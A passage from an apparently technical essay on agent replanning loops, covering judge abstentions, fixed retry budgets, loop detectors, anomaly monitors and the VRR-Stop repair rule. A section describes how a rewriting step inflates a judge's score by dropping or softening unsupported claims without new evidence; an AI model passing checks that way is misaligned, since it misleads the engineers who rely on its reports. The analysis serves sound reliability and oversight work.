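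If the log contains a 3.8-second query at the right moment, the claim about a slow query is grounded in a tool reading and is no longer an ungrounded inference. If it doesn't, the network measurement can test the other explanation.

The database might also deny access to the log. The judge's next reason should then mention the denial, because a planner that reads only "the slow-query log is missing" will probably ask for it again. A reason that stays the same while the situation changes can keep a loop going. Sending its reasons directly to the planner would not have helped Afoud and Wu's judge, which repeated word for word a demand that no plan could meet.

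How specific the reason is also matters. Oracle's software also includes a simpler evidence check, whose code appears in Oracle's *Reasoning*. The check's replanning guidance lists up to five ungrounded claims and recommends gathering evidence for them or revising those the agent cannot substantiate. The planner would learn from this that "a slow query caused the wait" lacks support, but it would still have to decide on its own to check the log.

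### More evidence or a different plan

Kamelhar says in the passage on the judge that the planner should respond to an abstention by gathering more evidence, but treats the plan itself as ill-posed in the closing recommendations. In the checkout case, both approaches lead to the same revision, because the plan lacked a step that would provide the evidence.

If the database never kept a slow-query log, a planner told to gather more evidence may look for the log under other names, on other servers and for other hours, and end up in the loop that the abstention should have broken. A planner that takes the plan to be ill-posed could instead turn to a question that the available records can answer, such as whether other services that use the same database slowed down at the same time. It could also settle for the narrower finding that the delay arises somewhere between the checkout server and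 the database, and leave the rest to the engineer.

The planner can also make the opposite mistake. If the log exists but the plan left it out, a planner that treats its whole approach as wrong may abandon the right explanation when one more query would have confirmed it.

GSAR's judge cannot reliably determine why evidence is missing, because it receives the report and the evidence but not the plan or the list of available tools. It can detect that there is no slow-query log. Unless the evidence includes a tool's error message, it cannot determine whether the planner didn't request the log, the request failed or no tool could fetch it. The agent's record of tool calls usually shows this. A developer could therefore have the judge name the missing evidence and have ordinary code add whether the agent has already requested it and what the request returned. This would not help with every abstention,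 since GSAR also counts unreadable judge output as an abstention.

### Faults in the loop

Put in plain words, Kamelhar's algorithm runs as follows:

```
make a plan, carry it out and write a report
judge the report and compute S
while S is below 0.80:
    if the judge abstained or S is below 0.65:
        if no replans remain:
            mark the report as degraded and stop
        revise the plan, carry it out and write a new report
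    else:
        rewrite the report
    judge the report and compute S
return the report
```

The rewriting branch has no counter. Kamelhar defines regeneration as rewriting the text while preserving the set of claims, and S depends only on the claims. If the judge classifies the same five claims in the same way, the report about the overloaded server scores 0.757 again, the system rewrites it again, and the loop never ends. The accompanying text allows only one rewrite per evaluation, but every rewrite leads to a new evaluation, so this doesn't limit the total number of rewrites. According to the text, a failed rewrite also escalates to a replan, but the loop has no step that does this. The limit on replans doesn't stop the loop either, because the system never reaches the replanning step.

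The algorithm can also miss an abstention altogether. It checks the judge's status only inside the loop, which it enters only if S is below 0.80. The checkout report scores 0.82, so if the judge fills in the claim lists and abstains, as in the table above, the system releases the report without checking for an abstention. A judge that left the lists empty whenever it abstained would avoid this, because an empty set of claims scores 0.5, but Kamelhar's specification of the judge's output does not require this.

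Small changes repair both faults and deliver the reason:

```
while S is below 0.80 or the judge abstained:
    if the judge abstained, or S is below 0.65,
            or the agent has already rewritten this report:
        if no replans remain:
            mark the report as degraded and stop
        revise the plan, using the abstain reason and the gaps
        carry it out and write a new report
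    else:
        rewrite the report
    judge the report and compute S
```

Each plan now gets at most one rewrite. With GSAR's default limit of two replans, the loop stops after at most three rewrites and six calls to the judge. The original loop returns its latest report even if an earlier one scored higher, so the program should keep the highest-scoring one.

These faults are in the published algorithm and may not be in the software. Oracle has released the code as open source since the paper appeared, and an Oracle feature list includes "abstain" as a fourth decision alongside proceed, regenerate and replan. This suggests the code handles an abstention separately from the score.

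### Passing by saying less

Regeneration that preserved every claim could raise the score only if the judge assessed the same claims differently. But in Kamelhar's worked example, the rewriter drops or softens the two weak claims, which raises the score. Removing both gives S = 2.80 / 2.80 = 1. Removing only the unsupported claim about the runaway job gives 2.80 / 3.10 ≈ 0.90, so the system would release a report that still calls the overload brief, which a log contradicts.

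Softening a claim can have a similar effect. Suppose the rewriter changes "this likely reflects a runaway background job" to "a runaway job is another possibility", and the judge now classes the claim as complementary. The claim moves into the numerator, giving S = 3.40 / 3.70 ≈ 0.92, even though the agent has learned nothing new about the job.

Kamelhar recognises part of the problem and proves that leaving out contradicted claims inflates the score. GSAR prevents this by keeping those claims in the denominator, which works as long as they remain in the report. After a rewrite, the judge scores only the claims it finds in the new text, so contradicted claims that were removed no longer count.

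Removing an unsupported diagnosis is often right, because a wrong one can send the engineer to the wrong machine. But without its diagnosis, the checkout report gets a perfect score of 1 even though it contains nothing about what to fix. The simpler check in Oracle's software is even more lenient. According to Oracle's user guide, *Reasoning*, it either drops unsupported claims or sends them back for more research, and its code gives a perfect score to a report with no claims. GSAR's score of 0.5 for an empty report is safer, because it leads to a replan.

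A developer can keep the benefit of rewriting by recording what the rewriter removes. The final report would then list the withdrawn claims as open questions, noting, for example, that the agent has not established the cause or read the slow-query log. The judge could also check separately whether the claims have support and whether the report answers the engineer's question. An unanswered question is a reason to replan even at a score of 1.

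### Asking, checking once or handing over

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, have the agent abstain earlier, before it calls a tool. They focus on actions that change things, such as paying a bonus or deleting a database, where a wrong guess may be impossible to undo. Common benchmarks reward completed tasks, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores as well as one that checked it. They call the resulting incentive to go ahead regardless "compliance bias".

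Their framework matches the response to what is missing. If a required detail is absent, the agent asks the user for that detail. If the agent cannot confirm the state of a system, it makes one limited check and then either continues or hands the task to a person. If nobody has approved a binding or high-impact step, the agent states what it is about to do and asks for approval of that step. Each pause leaves a record of the unmet condition and what the agent did about it.

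In one test scenario, an agent must "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" at a company with two employees called Sarah. Code around the payment tool checks the request against the tool's list of required fields, blocks the payment, and reports that the employee number and the reason for the bonus are missing. This is about as useful as a reason for abstaining can be, and the code can be so exact because the tool's definition lists what a valid payment needs. A diagnosis has no such list, so GSAR's judge has to infer that the slow-query log would distinguish between the two possible causes.

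The framework's routes still suggest something that GSAR lacks, which is a way to match the response to the reason for the abstention. GSAR sends every abstention to the planner, and the planner can only write another plan. In the checkout case, a timeout on the slow-query log needs only one more request, not a new investigation. If the database refuses access, someone with the right permission has to step in. If the alert does not identify which of the shop's databases is involved, it may be quickest to ask the engineer.

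Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested their checks with seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel and server administration. The agent lacked a detail, a confirmation or an approval in 120 hazardous tasks and had everything it needed in the 24 safe ones. Without instructions about caution, the models held back in 50.8–80.0% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the model. With checks in code outside the model, the range was 87.5–90.8%. Prompting the models to be cautious had erratic effects. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 safe tasks without that prompt, only one with it, and 22 with the checks in code.

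Part of that recovery may have come from the prompt that accompanied the code, which also told the agent not to ask again once the user had agreed. The cautious prompt had no such instruction. Whenever the code blocked an agent, it named the unmet condition, as its design guarantees, so the results show that code can reliably produce specific reasons. But the experiment followed each agent only as far as the pause and did not measure whether the agent then used the reason to obtain what it needed.

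### Writing the check before the work

A planner can also define success in advance. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) built VeriMAP, a system whose planner attaches checks to every step of its plan. Some are short Python tests, and others are written criteria for a language model to apply. A smaller model carries out each step, and the result must pass all the checks.

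When a check fails, the smaller model receives the error trace or the judge's explanation and tries again, for up to three attempts. If the step still fails, the planner writes a new plan. Its prompt contains the original instructions, the failed plan, and the inputs and outputs of the failed step and of the two generations of steps that fed into it. The prompt ends with an instruction to address the earlier problems in the new plan.

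In the checkout case, the planner might require the diagnosis to cite an entry in the slow-query log from the minute of the alert. Writing that requirement could by itself reveal that no step collects the log. But VeriMAP's judge can only pass or fail a result, so a wrong diagnosis and one that nobody can verify yet both fail. The planner has to infer which of the two occurred from the explanation and the trace.

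One of Xu and colleagues' examples shows how a precise check can help. A competition problem asks for a value of x for which no value of a satisfies an equation. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, but only 2 is correct, because at −2 the numerator is also zero and the equation holds for every a. A general-purpose judge accepted both values. VeriMAP's planner had written a Python test that exposed the error, and the smaller model corrected its answer on the next attempt.

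VeriMAP solved 31.1% of BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, in a single pass and 40.5% with further attempts. On mathematics olympiad problems, its score rose from 32.0% to 41.2%. A comparison system with a general-purpose judge gained nothing on the programming tasks and 5.4 percentage points on the olympiad problems. Xu and colleagues conclude that checks written by the planner provide more informative signals for replanning.

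A simpler explanation for the programming results is that the comparison system rarely detected its failures, so the quality of its reasons made little difference. It solved 28.4% of the tasks, and its judge wrongly accepted the answers to all of the other 71.6%. It averaged 1.07 plans per task, against 1.85 for VeriMAP. The single-pass versions also did not retry individual steps, so the gains do not show how much a new plan helped compared with a second try at the old one. The programming test also has only 74 tasks, and the gain amounts to seven of them.

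Xu and colleagues leave open which information about a failure the planner should receive, but suggest giving it the type of error instead of the full history. Verma's finding that models copy their own failed programs supports this suggestion. VeriMAP and GSAR's published algorithm both show the planner its failed plan, which it could copy in the same way. A shorter prompt might work better for the checkout agent, listing the reason for abstaining, the evidence already collected and the logs not yet opened.

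VeriMAP is meant to give up after five replans, but in the printed algorithm each new plan returns the program to line 1, and line 2 resets the replan count to zero. The count never exceeds one, so a task that keeps failing never reaches the limit. GSAR's rewriting branch has the same defect in another form. Both designs need a working limit to stop the loop when the reason given to the planner doesn't lead to a better plan.

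## The case for a fixed retry budget

Ordinary code outside the language model enforces a retry budget by counting the agent's attempts or spending and stopping it at the limit. If an agent may replan N times and no round costs more than c, the task costs at most (N + 1)c. This limit holds even if the judge rejects every report and the planner never changes its plan.

Other remedies need a reliable judge or planner, but a cap needs only a correct counter. Developers can get even that wrong, as VeriMAP's reset and GSAR's uncounted rewrites show. Each round must also end, because a program that waits forever for one tool never reaches the cap. *LocalLSTC* (Li, Paik and Sui, 2026) describes an agent that operates a desktop computer using models small enough to run locally. Its program abandons any command that runs longer than 180 seconds.

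The term "retry budget" comes from distributed computing, where clients that keep resending failed requests can overload a server already under strain. In 2016, Google's engineers described limiting each request to three attempts and retries to 10% of a client's requests.

### What the budget counts

| Unit | What it limits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | The number of retries, rewrites or replans | How much more a replan costs than a rewrite |
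| Tokens | The text the model reads and writes | Tool charges and the load on the systems the tools query |
| Money | The bill for models and tools | Delay |
| Time | How long the user waits | Many expensive calls made in parallel |

Rounds are the easiest to count, but each one can take more tokens and time as the agent's history grows. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a simulated navigation task. With one agent, a replanning prompt averaged 2,847 tokens and the call took 2.3 seconds. With eight agents sharing their messages, the prompt averaged 38,924 tokens and the call took 29.7 seconds. A cap of three replans would therefore allow far more tokens and time in the second case.

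If the limit is on tokens or money, a call that starts just under it can finish well over it. The program should check before each call whether the remaining budget covers the most that the call could use.

Stating a budget in the prompt is the weakest way to enforce it, because the model then has to keep count and follow the limit. A safer way is to have the program that runs the loop refuse another round. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a 2025 toolkit for building agents, came with a default limit of ten turns, each consisting of one model call and any resulting tool calls. The company that serves the model can also cut the agent off, as happened in Afoud and Wu's pilot, but this may stop every other agent on the same account and leave no chance to save the work.

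Limits at one level multiply with limits at the next. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, built an agent that plans a list of conditions, such as "the hotel is booked", and checks each one before going on to the next. After several failed attempts at a condition, it replans the rest of the list. They set three limits for each of their five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Attempts before a replan | Replans per condition | Steps in the whole task |
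|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner (trips) | 3 | 5 | 60 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 30 | 5 | 500 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| HotpotQA (two-step questions) | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| MuSiQue (two- to four-step questions) | 3 | 2 | 25 |

The longest TravelPlanner trips have 23 conditions. The agent can make three attempts at each condition before the first replan and three after each of five replans, for a total of 18. These two inner limits alone would allow 414 attempts across the 23 conditions, but the outer limit stops the agent at 60. ScienceWorld has a higher attempt limit because its simulator often rejects actions that the model writes in free text.

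A cap on each agent can fail to stop a loop between agents. Suppose the coordinator in the checkout case asks the database specialist for a cause, and the specialist suggests the network. The network specialist finds nothing and suggests the database. If each request starts a new specialist with a new counter, each one stays within its limit while the coordinator passes the question back and forth. A limit on the coordinator's replans would not help if the program counts these requests as ordinary steps of the current plan. The developer can stop the loop by giving the whole investigation one budget that all agents share.

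### Why each further retry is worth less

A failed retry is evidence that the next one will fail too. Suppose that retrying can fix 70% of failures and that each retry of a fixable failure works half the time. The first retry then has a 35% chance of success. If it doesn't work, the original failure is more likely than before to be one of the 30% that no retry can fix.

| Failed retries so far | Chance that the failure is fixable | Chance that the next retry works | Failures fixed in total after that retry |
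|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 35% | 35% |
| 1 | 54% | 27% | 53% |
| 2 | 37% | 18% | 61% |
| 3 | 23% | 11% | 66% |
| 4 | 13% | 6% | 68% |

In general, if r is the share of fixable failures and q the chance that a retry fixes one of them, the chance of success after k failed retries is:

p(k) = r·q·(1 − q)^k / (r·(1 − q)^k + 1 − r)

Another retry is worth making if p(k) times the value of a solved task exceeds the cost of the retry. If a retry costs $2 and a correct diagnosis is worth $10, the chance of success must exceed 20%, so the cap should be two. If the diagnosis is worth $20, the threshold drops to 10% and the cap should be four. The chance of success only falls with further retries, so once a retry is not worth its cost, later ones are not either.

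The calculation assumes that the judge recognises success and that failures are indistinguishable. An agent that can tell promising cases from hopeless ones could instead use the expected gain in each case to decide when to stop.

Earlier experiments fit this pattern, though with different numbers. When Haiku succeeded in the block-stacking test, it typically did so within two attempts, but a cap of two would have stopped Shinn and colleagues' household agent too early.

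Li and colleagues measured the value of a larger budget more directly, though they counted steps instead of retries. They tested their agent on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop. With its best model, the agent solved 61.1% of the tasks within 15 steps, 72.3% within 50 and 73.7% within 100. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps added 1.4 percentage points, less than the variation between runs.

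### How a changed plan alters the sum

In the example, "unfixable" means the agent can't fix the failure by repeating the same plan. After two failed retries, 63% of the remaining failures are unfixable. Suppose a new plan makes half of them fixable, as adding the slow-query log might, and the agent still has a 50% chance of fixing any fixable failure. The chance that the next attempt works is then 0.5 × (37% + 32%), or about 34%, compared with 18% for another retry. If an attempt costs $2 and a success is worth $10, the new plan is worth trying even though another retry is not, but it would not be worth trying if it cost $5.

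In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) compared two ways of retrying a run that a check had flagged. Returning the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts and letting it continue from there repaired 45% of the failures, compared with 16% for sampling the model again. Returning to the earlier step raised overall task success from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run. In the most effective version, the program told the agent the name of the check it had failed but none of the correct values.

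Two limits work better than a single count that restarts whenever the plan changes. One is a low limit on attempts that gather no new evidence, and the other is a higher limit, which nothing can reset, on the whole task. A program that restarts the count for any new wording would never stop the checkout agent, whose four plans all look different.

### How many replans to allow

Kamelhar recommends a limit of two or three replans, which is plausible, but the published experiments do not test it. Kamelhar defines a suitable measure, the average number of replans per report that eventually passes, but leaves it out of the results tables. The tables record one decision per report (release, rewrite or replan), so they cannot show how often a second or third replan succeeds.

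The choice of remedy affects how much of the retry budget is used. In a test with 1,000 deliberately flawed reports, GSAR sent between 283 and 455 to be rewritten, depending on the judge. A system without that option would have used part of its budget to replan each of these. The counts do not show how many of the rewritten reports then passed.

At first sight, Jeong and colleagues offer evidence against stopping early. They estimated how their agent would score if it stopped when it ran out of attempts at a condition instead of replanning:

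| Benchmark | With replanning | Stopping instead (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 96.7 | 74.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 59.2 | 27.5 |
| AssistantBench | 31.8 | 25.0 |
| HotpotQA | 67.2 | 49.6 |
| MuSiQue | 51.9 | 36.6 |

This comparison estimated what each run that had replanned would have scored if the agent had stopped instead, without rerunning the agent. The estimate was the run's recorded score multiplied by the share of the plan the agent had completed when it first ran out of attempts. If an agent had met four of eight conditions, then replanned and earned full marks, its estimated score for stopping was half marks. Because the multiplier never exceeds one, the estimated score for stopping could never exceed the recorded score.

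The method also deducts points from runs in which replanning achieved nothing. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge this for TravelPlanner, where the estimate falls because the completed part of the plan is shorter rather than because replanning would have made the task succeed. On the question-answering benchmarks, an agent that stopped halfway might score zero or guess the answer from what it had found, so the true loss could be larger or smaller than the estimate.

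In the recorded runs on ScienceWorld, those that replanned once did as well as those that never did, while on TravelPlanner the score fell steadily as the number of replans rose. Harder tasks probably need more replans, which would explain part of the decline. About 76% of the failures on MuSiQue occurred because the search tool did not find the necessary text. The judge rejected each unsupported answer, and the agent kept trying without a better one until its budget ran out. In these cases, a larger budget would mostly lead to more rejections unless the agent also changed how it searched.

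### Loop detectors

A loop detector can stop an agent well before it reaches the cap. The one in LocalLSTC works as follows:

1. The program turns each action and its result into a fingerprint, a standard form that removes incidental differences in formatting.
2. It counts how often the same pair of action and result recurs. The limit is three for command-line and software calls, and five for mouse and keyboard actions. A separate rule blocks a mouse or keyboard command when the planner issues it for the third time in a row.
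3. At the limit, the program does not carry out the next repetition. The blocked attempt still uses up one of the agent's steps.
4. The program tells the planner to switch to another target, tool or approach before retrying.
5. After three stalls in a row, it ends the task as a failure.

A block is temporary, so the planner can return to the action after trying something else. This matters when a page was slow to load or a record arrived late.

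A second rule covers actions that differ but achieve nothing. If three consecutive steps towards the same subgoal leave the screen unchanged, the program records a stall. Command-line steps are not counted, since a command can make progress without changing the screen. However, the program compares subgoals word for word, ignoring only differences in spacing. If the planner changes "open the settings page" to "go to the settings page", the program treats this as a new subgoal and resets the stall count to zero. The fingerprints would still catch repeated actions, and the 100-step limit would end the task in any case.

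*Fat-Cat* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts errors instead of actions, and its agent must replan when the same error occurs three times in a row. This rule would suit the checkout case better, because the judge raises the same objection to every plan even though the plans differ. If the program reduces each objection to the missing item, "slow-query log", the third objection triggers the rule. But the rule only forces another replan, which the checkout agent was going to make anyway, so it also needs a message about what to change and a cap on the number of replans.

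An action detector might miss the checkout loop. The three queries alternate, so a program that counts only consecutive repetitions finds none. One that counts repetitions over the whole investigation would find them, unless the results differ slightly each time. If processor use is 52% in one round and 53% in the next, the two results have different fingerprints, although the difference doesn't affect the diagnosis.

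In Locus, the Oracle toolkit Kamelhar used to run the GSAR experiments, a developer can mark a tool so that the agent's loop drops repeat calls with the same arguments. This is useful for a tool that makes a payment or deletes a file. For a tool that reads changing measurements, however, it could block a repeat call that would have returned new data.

The evidence that loop detectors increase success is weak. Li and colleagues removed stall and loop handling from an agent built on a 9-billion-parameter model, and its success rate on OSWorld fell from 47.6% to 45.1%. This version ran only once, so the difference could be due to chance. With the detector in place, only 4.5% of tasks triggered a stall or repetition, and their average score was 34.3%. Those tasks contribute about 1.5 percentage points to the overall success rate, so even failing all of them would not explain a fall of 2.5 points.

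The saving in resources is larger. Without the handling, the agent used 13% more tokens and took 32% longer per task. Yang and colleagues report that *Fat-Cat* lost 6.5 percentage points on HotpotQA and 8 on programming exercises when they removed the component that contains the loop rule. That component also checks every tool result against the plan, so the loop rule may account for little of the loss.

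A detector set to three repetitions would have stopped Funnel's agent long before its 254th identical query. The agent would still have had only the 20-row preview, and a general instruction to try another approach might not have helped it get the remaining rows.

### Detecting trouble from the run's data

Dubey's monitor looks for departures from normal behaviour instead of exact repetition. It reads data about each step, including the text the agent produced, how confident the model was in its words, which tool it called and how long the call took. From healthy runs alone, it learns to predict the next step's data, and it measures how far the actual data depart from the prediction. One odd step means little, so the monitor keeps a running total:

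S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − κ)

Here z(t) is the size of the surprise at step t, and κ is an allowance the monitor subtracts at each step. With κ = 1, surprises of 0.5, 2, 2 and 2 give running totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the threshold is 2.5, the alarm sounds at the fourth step. Dubey sets the threshold from healthy runs so that about 5% of them would trigger the alarm.

Dubey reports that the monitor caught 71% of failures at that setting. If 20 of 100 runs were going to fail, the monitor would flag about 14 of them, along with 4 of the 80 healthy runs. About one in five flagged runs would therefore be healthy, so it is better to check a flagged run than to stop it automatically.

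Loops are among the easier failures to detect this way. In the sets of real-tool runs that contained loops, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of the loops in each set. It adds less than a millisecond per step, far less than a call to a language model takes.

However, developers have to calibrate the monitor for each system. When Dubey calibrated it on one small model and used it on another, it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. On a collection of runs from another research group, it caught only 4.8% of failures at the intended false-alarm rate. In 61% of those failures, the run ended within three steps of going wrong, which gave the monitor's total little time to build up. A long loop gives the monitor more time, but a developer who has just changed the model or the tools can't rely on the old threshold, whereas a cap on rounds works right away.

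### Deciding when a replan may happen

BRACE, the controller that Liu and colleagues built for robots and simulated vehicles, limits how often an agent replans and how much text the planner receives. A failed action, a timer or a safety warning can trigger a replan. BRACE normally allows it only if the agent has taken at least δ steps since the last replan and at least ω steps since the plan last changed:

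u = 1 if there is a trigger, Δ ≥ δ and κ ≥ ω; otherwise u = 0

BRACE uses two step counts to limit when an agent can replan, and the planner runs only when these limits allow it. Suppose one count is set to 3, the other is set to 0, and a trigger occurs at every step from 10 to 13. The agent replans at step 10, continues with its plan at steps 11 and 12, and may replan again at step 13. BRACE can relax these rules after repeated failures.

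If BRACE allows the replan, it sets a token limit for the prompt and a deadline for the call. A component called E-RECAP then shortens the prompt. It keeps the task description at the beginning and the most recent text, and fills the remaining space with the words a small trained model scores as most useful.

None of this ends a loop, since the waiting rule still permits about T/δ replans over T steps. BRACE therefore needs a separate cap on the total, and its results are evidence more about the resources each replan uses than about how many replans to allow.

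In the hardest simulated task, in which robots pass a shoe to one another, agents without BRACE never succeeded. With BRACE and E-RECAP, they succeeded in 80% of episodes, but they replanned more often, 36.8 times per episode instead of 30.4. The share of replans that missed the deadline fell from 27.6% to 4.6%. Faster replanning is the more likely explanation for the improvement, though the experimental setup lists only ten episodes per version.

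Shortening the prompt also accounted for most of the reduction in missed deadlines in the navigation task. With neither BRACE nor shorter prompts, 85.5% of replans missed their deadline. BRACE alone left the figure at 85.3%, while shorter prompts alone cut it to 3.6%. Keeping only the most recent text cut it to zero.

Liu and colleagues also ran a simplified simulation to test the waiting rules. With no waiting, BRACE succeeded in 98.3% of episodes and called the planner about 14 times per episode. With δ = 3 and ω = 2, success fell to 78.3% and calls rose to about 22. Forced waiting may have blocked replans that would have resolved a deadlock early, which then led to more replans later. Recognising a deadlock quickly mattered more. When BRACE gathered evidence of a deadlock over five steps instead of one, with no waiting rules, success fell to 6.7%.

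In tests on a real robot arm, by contrast, the arm replanned about twice per episode with BRACE and E-RECAP, and three to four times without them. With them, it succeeded in 10 of 25 attempts at picking up fruit, compared with 6 without, and in 8 of 25 attempts at pushing an object into place, compared with 3. Neither difference in success rate is large enough on its own to rule out chance.

A short wait makes sense for the checkout agent when the missing measurement is due in a minute. If the log is available but the plan omits it, waiting only delays the diagnosis.

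### A cap does not solve the task

A cap ends the loop without fixing the fault in the checkout page, but thirty plans without the slow-query log would not fix it either. With a cap of two replans, the engineer learns after a few minutes that requests are waiting for the database and that the agent has not found out why. Without a cap, the engineer may learn the same thing an hour later and pay more for it.

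A cap abandons some tasks that another attempt would have solved. In the earlier example, a cap of two retries fixes 52.5 of every 100 failures, while unlimited retries would eventually fix 70. But each round of retries uses more attempts per fixed failure than the last, rising from about three in the first round to more than five in the third and almost sixteen in the fifth. How many attempts are worthwhile depends on the task. A developer might accept sixteen attempts to find a fault that is costing the shop thousands of dollars an hour, but not to correct a weekly summary.

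A failed check should still count as failed when the agent reaches the retry cap. In the AssistantBench version of Jeong and colleagues' agent, the program accepts any finding with some substance after two consecutive rejections, on the grounds that partial data scores better than an endless loop. That may be sensible on a benchmark that gives partial credit, but an engineer needs to know that the check failed, whatever form the unfinished result takes.

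A fixed cap also allows a hopeless investigation as many attempts as one that needs only one more query, and it permits repairs that could damage a correct result as readily as repairs that could only improve it.

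## The case for stopping when another repair is likely to do harm

When the judge wrongly rejects a correct report, the next repair may turn it into a wrong one.

VRR-Stop, the stopping rule from *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, weighs the chance that another repair will fix a bad result against the chance that it will break a good one. The agent continues only if the expected change is an improvement.

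### From votes to a decision

The rule needs four error rates, two for the judge and two for the component that makes the repairs:

| Rate | What happens | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance, ρ₀ | The judge accepts an invalid result | 0.3 |
| False rejection, ρ₁ | The judge rejects a valid result | 0.2 |
| Repair, α | A repair makes an invalid result valid | 0.2 |
| Damage, β | A repair makes a valid result invalid | 0.4 |

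The agent puts the same result to the judge M times and counts the acceptances, S. If b₀ is the probability that the result was valid before the vote, the probability afterwards is:

b = b₀(1 − ρ₁)^S ρ₁^(M−S) / [b₀(1 − ρ₁)^S ρ₁^(M−S) + (1 − b₀)ρ₀^S (1 − ρ₀)^(M−S)]

One more repair would change that probability by:

G = (1 − b)α − bβ

The first term is the chance of fixing an invalid result, and the second is the chance of breaking a valid one. They are equal at b* = α/(α + β). The agent repairs when b is below b* and otherwise keeps the current result. The judge's error rates affect the estimate b but not the boundary, which depends only on how well repairs work.

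With the rates in the table, b* is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. If 70% of first results are valid and the judge votes four times, the rule gives these decisions:

| Acceptances out of four | Chance that the result is valid | Expected change from a repair | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | +0.19 | Repair |
| 1 | 0.13 | +0.12 | Repair |
| 2 | 0.58 | −0.15 | Keep |
| 3 | 0.93 | −0.36 | Keep |
| 4 | 0.99 | −0.39 | Keep |

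The agent keeps the result after a tied vote because the tie only lowers the result's chance of being valid from 0.70 to 0.58, and a repair is twice as likely to break a valid result as to fix an invalid one.

A tie can also lead to the opposite decision. If the first result gets one acceptance and the agent repairs it, the new version has a 25% chance of being valid before anyone judges it. A tie of two acceptances out of four then lowers that chance to 16%, so the agent repairs again.

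An agent that ignored the votes and repaired everything would reduce the share of valid results from 70% to 48% after one round and 39% after two. The share would eventually settle at b*, which is 33%.

The rule is based only on the next repair, so it can make the agent stop too early. In the tied-vote example, suppose the agent has four repairs left. If it repairs when the votes are poor and stops when they are good, it ends with a valid result about 63% of the time, compared with 58% if it stops now. It does better because each repair produces a new version, and the votes help it recognise a good one. This advantage depends on later repairs working as well as the first, but they often work less well.

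### The stress test

The researchers tested VRR-Stop on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, wrote each solution, judged it with eight votes and made the repairs. To make repairs harmful, they altered the copy of the problem used for the repair and left the judge's copy unchanged.

In one problem, the model correctly worked out a charge of $75 from a rate per 10 minutes, but the answer received only four of the eight votes. The altered copy of the problem gave the rate per 17 minutes. The repaired answer, $40, was right for the altered problem but wrong for the original, and it received six votes.

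| Policy (500 problems) | Valid answers | Average repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| One repair every time | 24.6% | 1 |
| Five repairs every time | 11.6% | 5 |
| Repair until most votes accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |

The paper emphasises VRR-Stop's lead of 60.6 percentage points over a policy that always makes five repairs. But that policy keeps rewriting solutions the judge has already accepted, whereas an ordinary loop would stop. VRR-Stop leads a loop that stops when most votes accept by 3.2 points. Its lead over making no repairs is 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to +4.8, so the difference could be due to chance.

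In the first round, repairs fixed 32% of the invalid solutions and broke 79% of the valid ones. If those rates had held, the share of valid solutions would have settled near 29%. It fell to 11.6%, so repairs in later rounds must have been worse than those in the first.

VRR-Stop estimates the repair and damage rates from up to 300 pairs of solutions, each pair showing a solution before and after a repair, with both versions labelled valid or invalid. In the stress test, these pairs came from the same altered setting, so the rule already reflected how harmful the repairs would be. In another test, the alterations began only at the third repair. Stopping every run after two repairs would have left 86.7% of the answers valid, but with VRR-Stop only 69.3% were valid.

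On unaltered problems, the first repair fixed about 42% of invalid solutions and broke 2% of valid ones, which puts b* at 0.95. Five repairs raised the share of valid answers from 74.0% to 87.5%, while VRR-Stop reached 84.5%. Even on these problems, the chance of fixing a wrong answer had fallen to 3% by the fifth round.

A developer therefore can't choose one confidence level at which every agent should stop. A solution with a 60% chance of being valid is worth repairing in the unaltered setting, but not in the altered one.

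### When the judge cannot tell good from bad

When Llama-3-8B wrote, judged and repaired the solutions under the same kind of stress, VRR-Stop ended with 22.3% valid answers, compared with 80.3% for no repair. As a judge, Llama-3-8B accepted 39% of valid solutions and 36% of invalid ones, so its votes were almost useless for telling them apart.

The failure came from how VRR-Stop estimates the judge's error rates. It uses no labels and instead sorts solutions into two groups, those the judge accepts often and those it accepts rarely. When valid and invalid solutions get similar votes, these groups may not match the valid and invalid solutions. VRR-Stop estimated a false rejection rate of 8%, but the true rate was 61%. The agent therefore treated rejections as strong evidence of error and kept repairing correct solutions. Increasing the sample from 120 to 300 solutions made the estimate worse.

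For such cases, the researchers propose VRR-Guard, a fallback that keeps the best version so far. A new version replaces it only if it gets at least five more votes than that one, out of eight, so a version with four or more votes is never replaced. With the Llama judge, VRR-Guard kept 79.3% of answers valid.

That is still slightly below no repair, and the published procedure makes all five repairs before returning the version it kept. If a developer knows that the judge is close to guessing, turning repairs off uses less compute and works about as well. The developer can check this with a small set of labelled results by comparing how often the judge accepts valid and invalid ones.

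### Damage without altered problems

The language models in these tests had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers induced most of the damage. In other experiments, damage occurred without anyone inducing it.

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked two models to find and fix bugs in short C++ programs. The models saw neither test results nor their own earlier edits. In runs that began with a faulty program, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had these rates at its most predictable setting:

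| Type of edit | Failing programs fixed per round | Working programs broken per round | Boundary b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage at a time | 2.3% | 26.1% | 0.08 |
| Whole program rewritten | 10.1% | 7.3% | 0.58 |

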